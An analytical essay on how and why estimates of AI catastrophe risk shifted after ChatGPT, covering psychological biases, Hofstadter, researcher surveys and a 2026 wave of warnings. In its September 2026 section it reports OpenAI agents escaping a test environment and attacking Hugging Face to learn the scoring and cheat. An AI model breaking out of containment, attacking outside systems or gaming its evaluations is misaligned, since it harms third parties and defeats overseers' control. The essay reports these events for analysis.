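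It may also be impossible to say exactly how much of a person's alarm came from each cause. Bengio's alarm came from a combination of GPT-4, old arguments about losing control of AI, and Hinton's talk. Hinton's warning might have had little effect on him in 2021, and GPT-4 might have worried him less if nobody had written about losing control. When two causes work only in combination, neither can be assigned a percentage of the change.

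## Whether talking with a fluent machine moved beliefs too far

People could also have become too alarmed without copying anyone. In the months after November 2022, millions of people asked a chatbot a question and got a polite, fluent answer, and the experience may have affected them more than it should have. Vividness, processing fluency and anthropomorphism, all of which psychologists have studied, could cause such an overreaction. All three can distort judgement, but it is much less clear that they make people expect a catastrophe. In surveys, the people who use chatbots most tend to worry less about AI.

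### Vivid experiences and dull statistics

Information is vivid when it is concrete, emotionally striking and easy to picture. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in 1980 that vivid information influences people more than dull information because they pay more attention to it, think about it longer and remember it better. If so, one startling evening with GPT-4 could influence someone more than a survey in which thousands of researchers gave a median estimate of 5%.

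The experimental evidence that vivid messages persuade people more than dull ones is weak. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed it in 1982 and found that vivid messages were usually no more persuasive. Individual case histories often influenced people more than statistics, but this may only mean that people make poor use of statistics. The reviewers thought vividness might still matter when vivid and dull information compete for attention, as a chatbot and a survey would.

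Researchers continued to disagree about the effect. *Beyond the Obvious* cites several experiments for the view that vivid information gets disproportionate weight in decisions. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, explained why vividness often has no effect and can even backfire. They proposed that it brings more related information to mind, and that attitudes then depend on whether that information is favourable.

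On this account, two people could both have a vivid experience with GPT-4 and only one become more worried, because it made that person think of murderous robots in films and the other think of the hour it had just saved them.

### Fluency can also make things seem safe

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. People tend to mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed volunteers statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. The volunteers were more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true. Daniel Oppenheimer similarly found that readers thought writers less intelligent when their prose was needlessly complicated.

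A chatbot's answers are grammatical, well organised and usually easy to read, so users may overestimate both their accuracy and the system's intelligence. Users who did so in 2023 might have expected human-level AI too soon.

But fluency can also reduce perceived danger. Hyunjin Song and Schwarz found that people rated invented food additives as more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce. A chatbot that is pleasant to read may therefore seem both cleverer and safer than it is. The first error would raise someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe and the second would lower it, and these experiments don't show which effect is larger.

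### Seeing a mind in the machine

Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental states to something that isn't human. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user had typed and used simple rules to turn the text into a question or a prompt. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. People's willingness to see understanding in such a program became known as the Eliza effect.

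ELIZA's users confided in it, and there is little sign that they feared it. But Weizenbaum became alarmed because he saw how readily people trusted his program.

In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, when they want to explain or predict something's behaviour, and when they lack human company. Epley and colleagues later found that lonelier people attributed more mental states to gadgets, including an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner. Chatbots seem to meet the first two conditions well. They use the word "I" and apologise, and few users know enough about neural networks to explain a chatbot's answers except in human terms.

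The theory implies that people should see less of a mind in a chatbot as they learn how it behaves, but the best-known survey on the question suggests otherwise. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US residents whether ChatGPT could have subjective experiences. About two-thirds saw at least some possibility that it did, and people who used it more often attributed more experience to it. Using a chatbot may strengthen the impression of a mind, but people who already have that impression may use chatbots more because they enjoy them more. When the University of Waterloo announced the results, it left the question of how individuals' views change over time to future research.

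Thinking that a system has experiences is also different from thinking it capable. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 people rate a language model's mental capacities and then decide whether to take its advice. Those who thought it more intelligent took more of its advice, but those who attributed more feelings to it did not. Arguments about catastrophe depend on capability and goals, since a system could defeat people without feeling anything. Wrongly thinking that ChatGPT is sad is therefore no reason to raise p(doom), although someone who thinks so might also assume that a system with feelings wants power.

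### When people mistake a model for a person

Some experiments distinguish how a model talks from how capable it is. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with either a person or a program and guess which it was. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual people 67%. Many based their guesses more on conversational style than on signs of intelligence.

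In a second experiment, published in 2025, each participant talked to a person and a program at the same time and had to choose the human. When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, participants chose it 73% of the time. They chose it 36% of the time without that instruction. The model's knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both cases, so the instruction about manner alone roughly doubled how often it passed for human.

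A user who judges a system's intelligence by how human it sounds could therefore be far off. But Jones and Bergen did not study whether talking with a humanlike model made anyone more afraid of AI.

### Whether people who use chatbots worry more

If conversation itself causes excessive fear, people who talk to chatbots most should worry most. Gallup found that 71% of daily users of generative AI in the United States called AI just another technological advancement rather than a new kind of threat, compared with 35% of those who never used it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference. Most non-users had negative opinions of the technology and its impact, while casual and proficient users were overwhelmingly positive. Only 6.5% of participants were non-users, so the result for that group is less certain.

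These comparisons cannot show that using a chatbot calms people, because those who dislike AI are presumably less likely to use one. Research on British people of working age gives somewhat better evidence. Those who used ChatGPT developed more favourable attitudes to AI, and were less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to want governments to limit it. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs to AI.

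*ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI*, a Danish study by Isaksen and colleagues, looked at how people's opinions of AI in healthcare changed over time. People who had tried ChatGPT were more likely to go from being undecided to seeing benefits, even though scepticism in general had grown. This is only indirect evidence about beliefs in catastrophe, because someone can believe AI will help doctors and still have a high p(doom).

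People who know more about AI seem to worry more about it, but the same doesn't seem true of people who use it. In a YouGov poll of 1,110 American adults in late 2024, 36% were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI (MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*). The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that students who had taken a computer science class on AI expected it to exceed human abilities sooner, and were more likely to agree that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Students who were already worried may have chosen the class, but students may also have heard the arguments for the danger there.

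Chatbot use and worry have nevertheless grown together in the United States. About half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that concern about AI has risen over the years. The lower level of worry among users than among non-users suggests that chatbot use is not the cause. Suppose 60% of non-users and 40% of users are worried. If the share of users rises from a third to a half and neither group changes its views, the share of worried people falls from about 53% to 50%. For worry to have risen overall, something else, such as news about jobs or about more capable systems, must have more than offset that fall.

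The results are strong evidence against the idea that the more people talk to a chatbot, the more they fear AI. It is still possible that first using one causes a shock that wears off. Most of the famous warnings came within six months of ChatGPT's release, when the shock would still have been fresh. Testing this would require people's p(doom) estimates from just before and just after they first used a chatbot, which neither Gallup nor the Danish researchers collected.

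Lower worry among users isn't necessarily more accurate either. A person who has asked a chatbot for 500 recipes has learned that it is safe for recipes, but has learned hardly anything about whether a much more capable successor would obey its developers.

### Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the emotional effect of these systems more openly than almost anyone. He won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from lifeless matter. He had always thought a machine could in principle think, but he expected it to take hundreds of years.

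As late as June 2022, Hofstadter called GPT-3's answers "cluelessly clueless" in an essay for *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague had asked it absurd questions. It suggested that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and it gave a date for the second time someone had transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Hofstadter concluded that there were no concepts behind its prose and that a conscious machine was at least decades away. He asked readers not to hold him to this, because the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

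Hofstadter's test was less damning than it looked. Slides by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, on the National Academies website, show that when GPT-3 was first told to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it did so for the one about moving the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* likewise argued that the model could say it didn't know if the prompt made clear that this was acceptable. Sejnowski suspected that such systems partly mirror whoever is questioning them. Hofstadter had looked for emptiness in GPT-3 and found it, while Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who interviewed his company's LaMDA model in 2022, came away convinced that it was sentient.

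A year after the essay, in the podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter*, Kim asked Hofstadter about recent advances in AI. Hofstadter said his "whole intellectual edifice" was collapsing. He had grown up with computers so rigid that one typing error could ruin a program. Then machines beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. He was also surprised that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, because his own theory of the self depends on loops.

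His reasoning was roughly that words have meaning if they systematically track things in the world over a long time. He thought ChatGPT's words increasingly did this, so he felt he had to grant them meaning. In his view, meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and admitted that he didn't know how far down it we were.

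Hofstadter told Kim that he thought about AI practically every day and was more depressed than he had been in a very long time. He felt inferior to systems that knew much more than he did and worked much faster. He gave no probability of catastrophe, though he called it "certainly conceivable" that AI would destroy humanity. He talked more about an outcome that many people wouldn't count as doom, in which people become insignificant and can no more understand AI than cockroaches can understand us.

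Some of this looks like the Eliza effect. Hofstadter said that with GPT-4 it "feels like" there is something that merits the word "I", whereas a pharmacy's phone system that says "Gotcha" feels mechanical. But he knew about the effect, having written about it in the 1990s, and he still noticed errors. He told Kim about a supposed proof by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false because n = 1 gives 4.

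His fear was also much older than ChatGPT. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post about the interview, notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. Melanie Mitchell, his former student and later LeCun's partner in the Munk Debate, wrote in a 2019 book that Hofstadter told a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. Years earlier, he had been shaken when an audience that included music professors mistook a computer program's imitation of a Chopin mazurka for the real one. He feared that creativity would turn out to be easy to mechanise. Language models can't have created that fear, though they made what he feared seem much closer.

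Days after the interview came out, *The Atlantic* published an essay by Hofstadter with a different emphasis. A reader had sent him a text that GPT-4 had written in his voice, and he disliked it intensely. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him calling such models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they fill the world with fakery. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning against treating systems with no experience of the world outside text as reliable authorities. The interview and the essay would give readers very different impressions of what he believed, though a person can fear that AI will soon surpass people and still think its present writing is fake.

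### Why fluent language was also evidence

Before ChatGPT, many experts had doubted that training a model to predict text could produce anything like general conversation. Hofstadter wrote in 2022 that he had never expected to see such achievements in his lifetime, and the new systems had surprised Hinton and Bengio too. A surprise of this kind is usually a good reason to change one's mind, which makes it harder to dismiss the reaction to ChatGPT as an illusion.

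The disagreement predates ChatGPT. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) describes emails in which Pinker, Marcus, Hofstadter and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Those who had focused on the blunders had more reason to revise their views when the next models made fewer of them.

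Fluency is weaker evidence of understanding if a machine without understanding is also likely to write fluently. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine understands what it writes, and expects a machine with understanding to write fluently 90% of the time.

| Chance that a machine without understanding writes fluently | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding after reading fluent text |
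|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 91% |
| 45% | 2 | 18% |

The first row is reasonable for someone who has only seen fluent writing from people. The second suits someone who knows that a model trained on vast amounts of text can write fluently while inventing facts. The Eliza effect can be seen as the mistake of using the first row when the second applies. A surprised expert in 2023 had to work out which row applied, and ignoring fluency would also have been a mistake.

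Philosophers disagree about how much the sceptical explanations show. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two common arguments against attributing minds to language models. One is that the models' humanlike behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar cases, as with Hofstadter's absurd questions. The other is that the training process explains the behaviour without any mental states. They find both arguments serious but not decisive, and think attributing beliefs to a model is easier to defend than attributing consciousness. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* similarly calls some of the debunking arguments hasty, since describing how a system computes doesn't automatically make talk of its beliefs redundant.

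### Manner or tasks

Bias and evidence should produce different reactions. If a chatbot's manner misled people, they should mention how it sounded or made them feel, and their concern should fade as they get used to it. If its abilities persuaded them, they should name tasks that surprised them, and their concern should last.

There is some evidence that Hinton and Bengio weren't simply misled by fluency. Hinton pointed to a specific task, explaining jokes, and his argument about digital learning doesn't depend on how a chatbot sounds. Bengio became more impressed with ChatGPT over the first month or two, whereas an illusion created by fluency would more likely have been strongest at the start. His concern also lasted into 2026.

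Hofstadter's reaction seems to have mixed a sense of an "I" behind the text with a fear that machines will surpass people. In a later letter to a reader, reprinted in Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he says he has received dozens of emails from people who think they have found consciousness in a chatbot. The more he reads of the chatbots' talk about selves and recursion, the emptier it sounds to him, and he warns the reader about the Eliza effect. So his sense of an "I" had faded with familiarity, at least in passages like these. In the letter, he doesn't mention his fear that machines will surpass people, which rested largely on tasks they really had mastered, such as chess and translation.

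People get used to real dangers, so a fear that fades was not necessarily caused by bias. People who live below a volcano may think about it less each year, although it is no safer. A fear may also last without good evidence, because someone who has publicly warned of a danger may find it hard to back down.

A better test would vary a chatbot's manner while keeping its abilities the same, as Jones and Bergen did when they gave GPT-4.5 a character to play. Researchers could randomly assign people who had never used a chatbot to a warm, chatty version or a flat, impersonal one, and ask for their p(doom) beforehand, the next day and six months later. If only the chatty version raised their estimates, and the rise was gone after six months, manner would be the likely cause. If both versions raised them equally and the rise lasted, it would be much more likely that the people alarmed in 2023 were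 responding to the machine's abilities.

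## What became of the estimates from 2024 to 2026

The estimates mostly did not fall after people got used to chatbots and the news moved on, which suggests that the alarm of 2023 was more than a fashion or a passing shock. Few of the well-known people who gave a figure in 2023 have since given a clearly different answer to the same question, and the average among AI researchers was slightly higher at the end of 2024 than a year earlier. In September 2026 a resignation at Anthropic set off a second wave of public warnings, and many of the figures newspapers quoted during it were years old.

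### People with a figure from 2023 and a later one

| Person | 2023 | Later | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% when pressed, and 10%, with no clear deadline | December 2024: 10–20% for extinction within 30 years. September 2026: 10% within ten years is not "unreasonable" | The deadline |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% for a catastrophe | 2026: warnings without a figure | No second number |
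| Paul Christiano | 22% for AI takeover, 46% for any irreversible damage within ten years of powerful AI | September 2026: "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term" | Words instead of a number |
| Scott Aaronson | 2% that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in extinction | October 2026: 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom | The question |
| Dario Amodei | Signed the extinction statement; lists usually give him 10–25% | September 2025: 25% that things go "really, really badly" | The outcome is vaguer |
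| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | April 2025: 70–80% | Very little |

Aaronson's figure seems to have risen the most, from 2% in 2023 to 50% in an October 2026 interview, but the two figures are barely comparable. In 2023 he answered a deliberately narrow question, while in 2026 he counted all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI is one of the causes. He may have changed his mind only a little or not at all.

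It is harder to tell whether Hinton's estimate rose. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His old range was 10% to 20% over 30 years. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10% per decade would add up to about 27% over 30 years, which is above that range. So he may have become more worried, or at least come to expect the danger sooner. He could also have held both views at once, if he had always thought that half of a 20% risk fell in the first ten years. He was also agreeing with someone else's number, and he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

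Christiano gave no new percentage in the statements that made news. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Axios also quotes him as expecting that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die". "I expect" suggests a probability above 50%, given that condition. In 2023 he had given a similar answer under a similar condition, putting the chance that human-built systems would take over at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. The phrase "very near term" seems new, because in his 2023 breakdown he measured deadlines from the arrival of powerful AI without saying when that would be.

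Kokotajlo's figure hardly changed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave 12% in an August 2025 interview, and Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Determining whether either man's estimate has changed since 2023 requires an earlier answer from him to the same question.

Lists of p(doom) figures make such comparisons harder because they mix dates. Shane Legg's 5–50% sometimes appears under May 2025, though he gave it in 2011. Christiano's entry is still 50%, dated to the newspaper headlines of May 2023, and his actual breakdown is in a footnote.

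Some people have avoided numbers. Sam Altman would say only that the probability was big enough to take seriously, in October 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in February 2024 that it was worth researching very carefully. Altman gave no percentage in his public warnings in 2023 either, so he did not withdraw one. Bengio's avoidance of numbers is more notable, because his 20% is among the most quoted figures of 2023. International Business Times reports that he told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to escape human control were "on the horizon", and that he has compared the current path to Russian roulette. He is plainly no less worried than before, but his metaphors are not a sound basis for a percentage.

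### AI researchers in December 2024

The best evidence about the wider field comes from AI Impacts, which ran its survey for a fourth time in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. AI Impacts announced them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the figures on extinction. AI Impacts again asked the broad question about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances.

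| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |
| Share who want more AI safety research | 70% | 72% |

A headline could truthfully say that the typical researcher's estimate had doubled. It would also be misleading, because when answers cluster on round numbers, the median can double although very few people have changed their minds. Take 1,000 researchers, of whom 520 answer 5% or less and 480 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. Now let 40 people move from 5% to 10%. There are then 480 at 5% or less and 520 at 10% or more, so the median is 10%, while the mean has risen by only

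40 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.2 percentage points.

Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024, 51% did so when AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question. Because the field was split almost evenly between people below 10% and people at or above it, a small shift in answers was probably enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

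The mean is the better guide here. The pooled answers of 1,489 people in 2024 averaged 18.2%. The three versions from 2023, pooled in the same way, averaged about 16.6%, so the mean rose by about 1.6 points. If the 2024 answers were as spread out as those from 2023, and a similar mix of people saw each version, the 95% range for the real change is about 0.2 to 3.1 points. This is fairly good evidence of a small increase.

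Even this increase might come from a change in who replied. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues the survey draws names from. If people at these companies are more worried than academics, as the events of 2026 suggest some of them are, the survey understates concern in the field as a whole.

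The timeline moved by another five years, after moving 13 years between 2022 and 2023. As before, these changes don't necessarily raise a probability estimate that has no deadline.

A person can also give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about other things. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought the use of AI to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible with a median of 10%, but they suggest that many researchers who give that number do not treat it as they would a 10% chance of dying in an operation next week.

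The respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The share who wanted it much slower rose from 5% to 9%.

### Specialists and forecasters

Three other groups answered questions about disaster in late 2025 and 2026. Their results look wildly different, mainly because the questions were.

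| Group | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI experts on a forecasting panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
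| 272 international AI experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030, judged separately for 24 risks | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, if nothing changes |

The 59 leaders were attending a meeting on existential risk and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers had invited people who already took the danger seriously, and one attendee complained that most of the guests held similar views. The answers still ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in timelines could account for only about 6% of the variation.

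The most useful comparison is with Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of similar specialists, which had medians of 20% and 30% and means of about 30% and 40%. Five years later, after the release of ChatGPT and a great deal of progress, the leaders' figures fall between his. The new question covers every cause of disaster, which should raise estimates, but sets a fixed deadline, which should lower them. Different people also answered the two surveys, but the results show no sign of a large rise among the people who had thought about the subject longest.

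Some respondents explained which outcomes they had counted. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted an outcome as disempowerment only if human values had more or less vanished from the future. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given quite different numbers in answer to the same question.

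The second group belongs to a panel that answers a new set of questions every few months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's probability of a global AI catastrophe depends heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

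A person who accepted both rows could become much more worried by watching AI improve, without learning anything about whether a given system is dangerous. Ignoring any pace between slow and rapid, if they gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, their risk by 2100 would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60% would increase the total to 6.8%. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

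AI specialists in the institute's 2022 tournament gave a 12% probability to much the same event by 2100. The 2026 panel's figure is no higher, even on the assumption of rapid progress. The two groups contained different people, so the comparison doesn't show that experts became less worried, but it is some evidence against the view that they have become much more pessimistic since ChatGPT.

The third group's answers are the easiest to misread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds. "Catastrophic" there meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses within five years, so a 10% answer in this study means something very different from a 10% p(doom). A severe failure of financial software could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. Five risks stayed above 10% even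 when the experts assumed pragmatic precautions, and two of them were environmental harm and inequality.

### Less attention and much the same estimates

Politicians' interest in extinction had declined in the meantime. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. The following month, Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. How far press coverage fell is less clear, because the count by Ryazanov and colleagues ends in May 2023. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were still warning of extinction in September 2025, when they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

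The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 found a small rise in respondents' estimates. If people had been frightened mainly by headlines and each other, one would expect their estimates to have fallen as the headlines became less frequent. The respondents answered anonymously, so unlike Hinton or Bengio, they had no public position to defend.

This counts against a contagion that needs constant publicity, but less against one with lasting effects. A researcher who picked up "10%" from a colleague in 2023 and never thought about it again could easily write 10% in 2024. New information can easily break a cascade, but a vice president's preference for another topic contains no information about whether people can control AI. The systems also kept improving throughout the lull, so estimates could have held steady because the evidence for them had not weakened.

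The public seems to have stayed worried as well. In October 2025, almost a year before the second wave, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports the poll, along with the finding that 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

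### September 2026

Events other than the release of a new chatbot contributed to the second wave. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led AI safety work at Anthropic, resigned with a warning, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the findings. Anthropic then disclosed a similar incident.

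In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI research, 1,171 employees of AI companies also said there was a real risk that AI would improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The letter gave no probability. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, wrote that he signed partly because it would help establish common knowledge, the same reason the Center for AI Safety had given for its one-sentence statement in 2023.

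On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay saying that internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then do the same. Two days later OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the same day. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people developing AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Axios soon counted over 110 million views of the post, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) puts the figure above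 170 million. A view only means that the post appeared on someone's screen, but no warning from 2023 that started on a forum or a podcast had reached anything like that many people.

Coxon's post did not give a percentage, but Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, gave one when he backed Coxon. He wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that this was his own view, not the company's, and that he considered the risk from present models low. The summary of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) was less careful, attributing the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and shortening the period to "this decade", which has about four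 years left.

Hubinger's claim is stronger than many of the numbers people compared it with, because it concerns human extinction and has a short deadline. If he gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and thinks that only superintelligence could kill everyone, he must put the risk of extinction, given its arrival, above 20%. Many people with a high p(doom) would give a lower figure than his for extinction. One safety researcher who discussed the February survey put AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and broadly accepted a colleague's estimate that a takeover has about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Multiplying the two gives about 9%.

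Others soon supported Coxon. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought AI could go badly in several ways, and that humanity would be lucky to avoid them all at the current pace. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and Altman agreed.

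A few weeks later, the non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. In his own post, he clarified that the 50% assumed someone creates superintelligence and reflected his uncertainty. SMARTmania reports the comparison but omits the assumption. Someone who agreed with Irving but gave superintelligence a 40% chance of ever existing would have a p(doom) of 20%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high.

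Palisade says its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12.

### Old figures in a new wave

Axios noted at the time that Hubinger was repeating what influential people in the field had been saying for years, and the table at the start of this section supports this. Hinton's 10–20% dated from 2024, and Amodei had given his 25% a year before Hubinger's statement. Readers who saw all these figures in one article in September 2026 could easily have concluded that the experts had suddenly become alarmed together, as readers did in 2023 when newspapers quoted surveys from before ChatGPT. The AI Impacts survey repeated the pattern almost exactly, as its answers were 21 months old when they were published in the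 middle of the uproar.

Hubinger's, Nanda's and Irving's numbers were new to most of the public. None comes with an earlier figure from the same person that would show a rise, so we know what these researchers thought in 2026 but not how their views had changed.

There is better evidence this time that people had been holding back. Coxon wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, while he heard "the same people express fear privately". He had worked at both companies and was in a position to know, but his post is one person's account and he was trying to persuade the public. Hubinger wrote "we really do earnestly believe" this, as though outsiders had doubted it. Coxon's account matches what Dan Hendrycks said in 2023 about industry leaders who voiced their concerns only in private. If Coxon is right, some people at the companies were still keeping their fears from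 the public after the first wave.

Imitation is also easier to see than in 2023. Hubinger was answering Coxon, and Hinton was answering a question about Hubinger's number. Once "10%" was in the headlines, others accepted, rejected or exceeded it. Hinton had given 10% before, so the influence on him was mostly on when he spoke and which deadline he spoke about. Even so, his agreement should not count as an independent judgement. Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) with Chan, Winter and others, so several of the most prominent voices that month had been working together on the same argument.

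People also revived the accusation of marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to stir up fear. Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon, who had left the company and was attacking it. It also doesn't fit the call for a slowdown very well, because investors responded by selling shares, according to Business Today. But one can't rule it out for everyone. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told an interviewer that people should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

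The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks the warnings are irresponsible for a different reason. He argues that AI systems have improved parts of themselves, such as their training algorithms, but that nobody has shown a process that can continue without people. He compares this to the attempt to make a living cell from simple chemicals. Chemists have spent 70 years producing many of the components, but still cannot get them to sustain one another. This is a fair warning against treating each new result as the start of a runaway process. But a cell has to maintain itself, whereas thousands of engineers maintain and improve the computers that AI systems run on. The argument also does not address most of Bengio's routes to disaster, since a capable system asked to design a virus would not need to improve itself first.

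It is not known whether the wave changed public opinion. Common Dreams reported on a poll, published the day after Coxon resigned, in which 68% of likely American voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But the pollsters must have collected most of the answers before anyone had read his post.

### Researchers surveyed in October 2026

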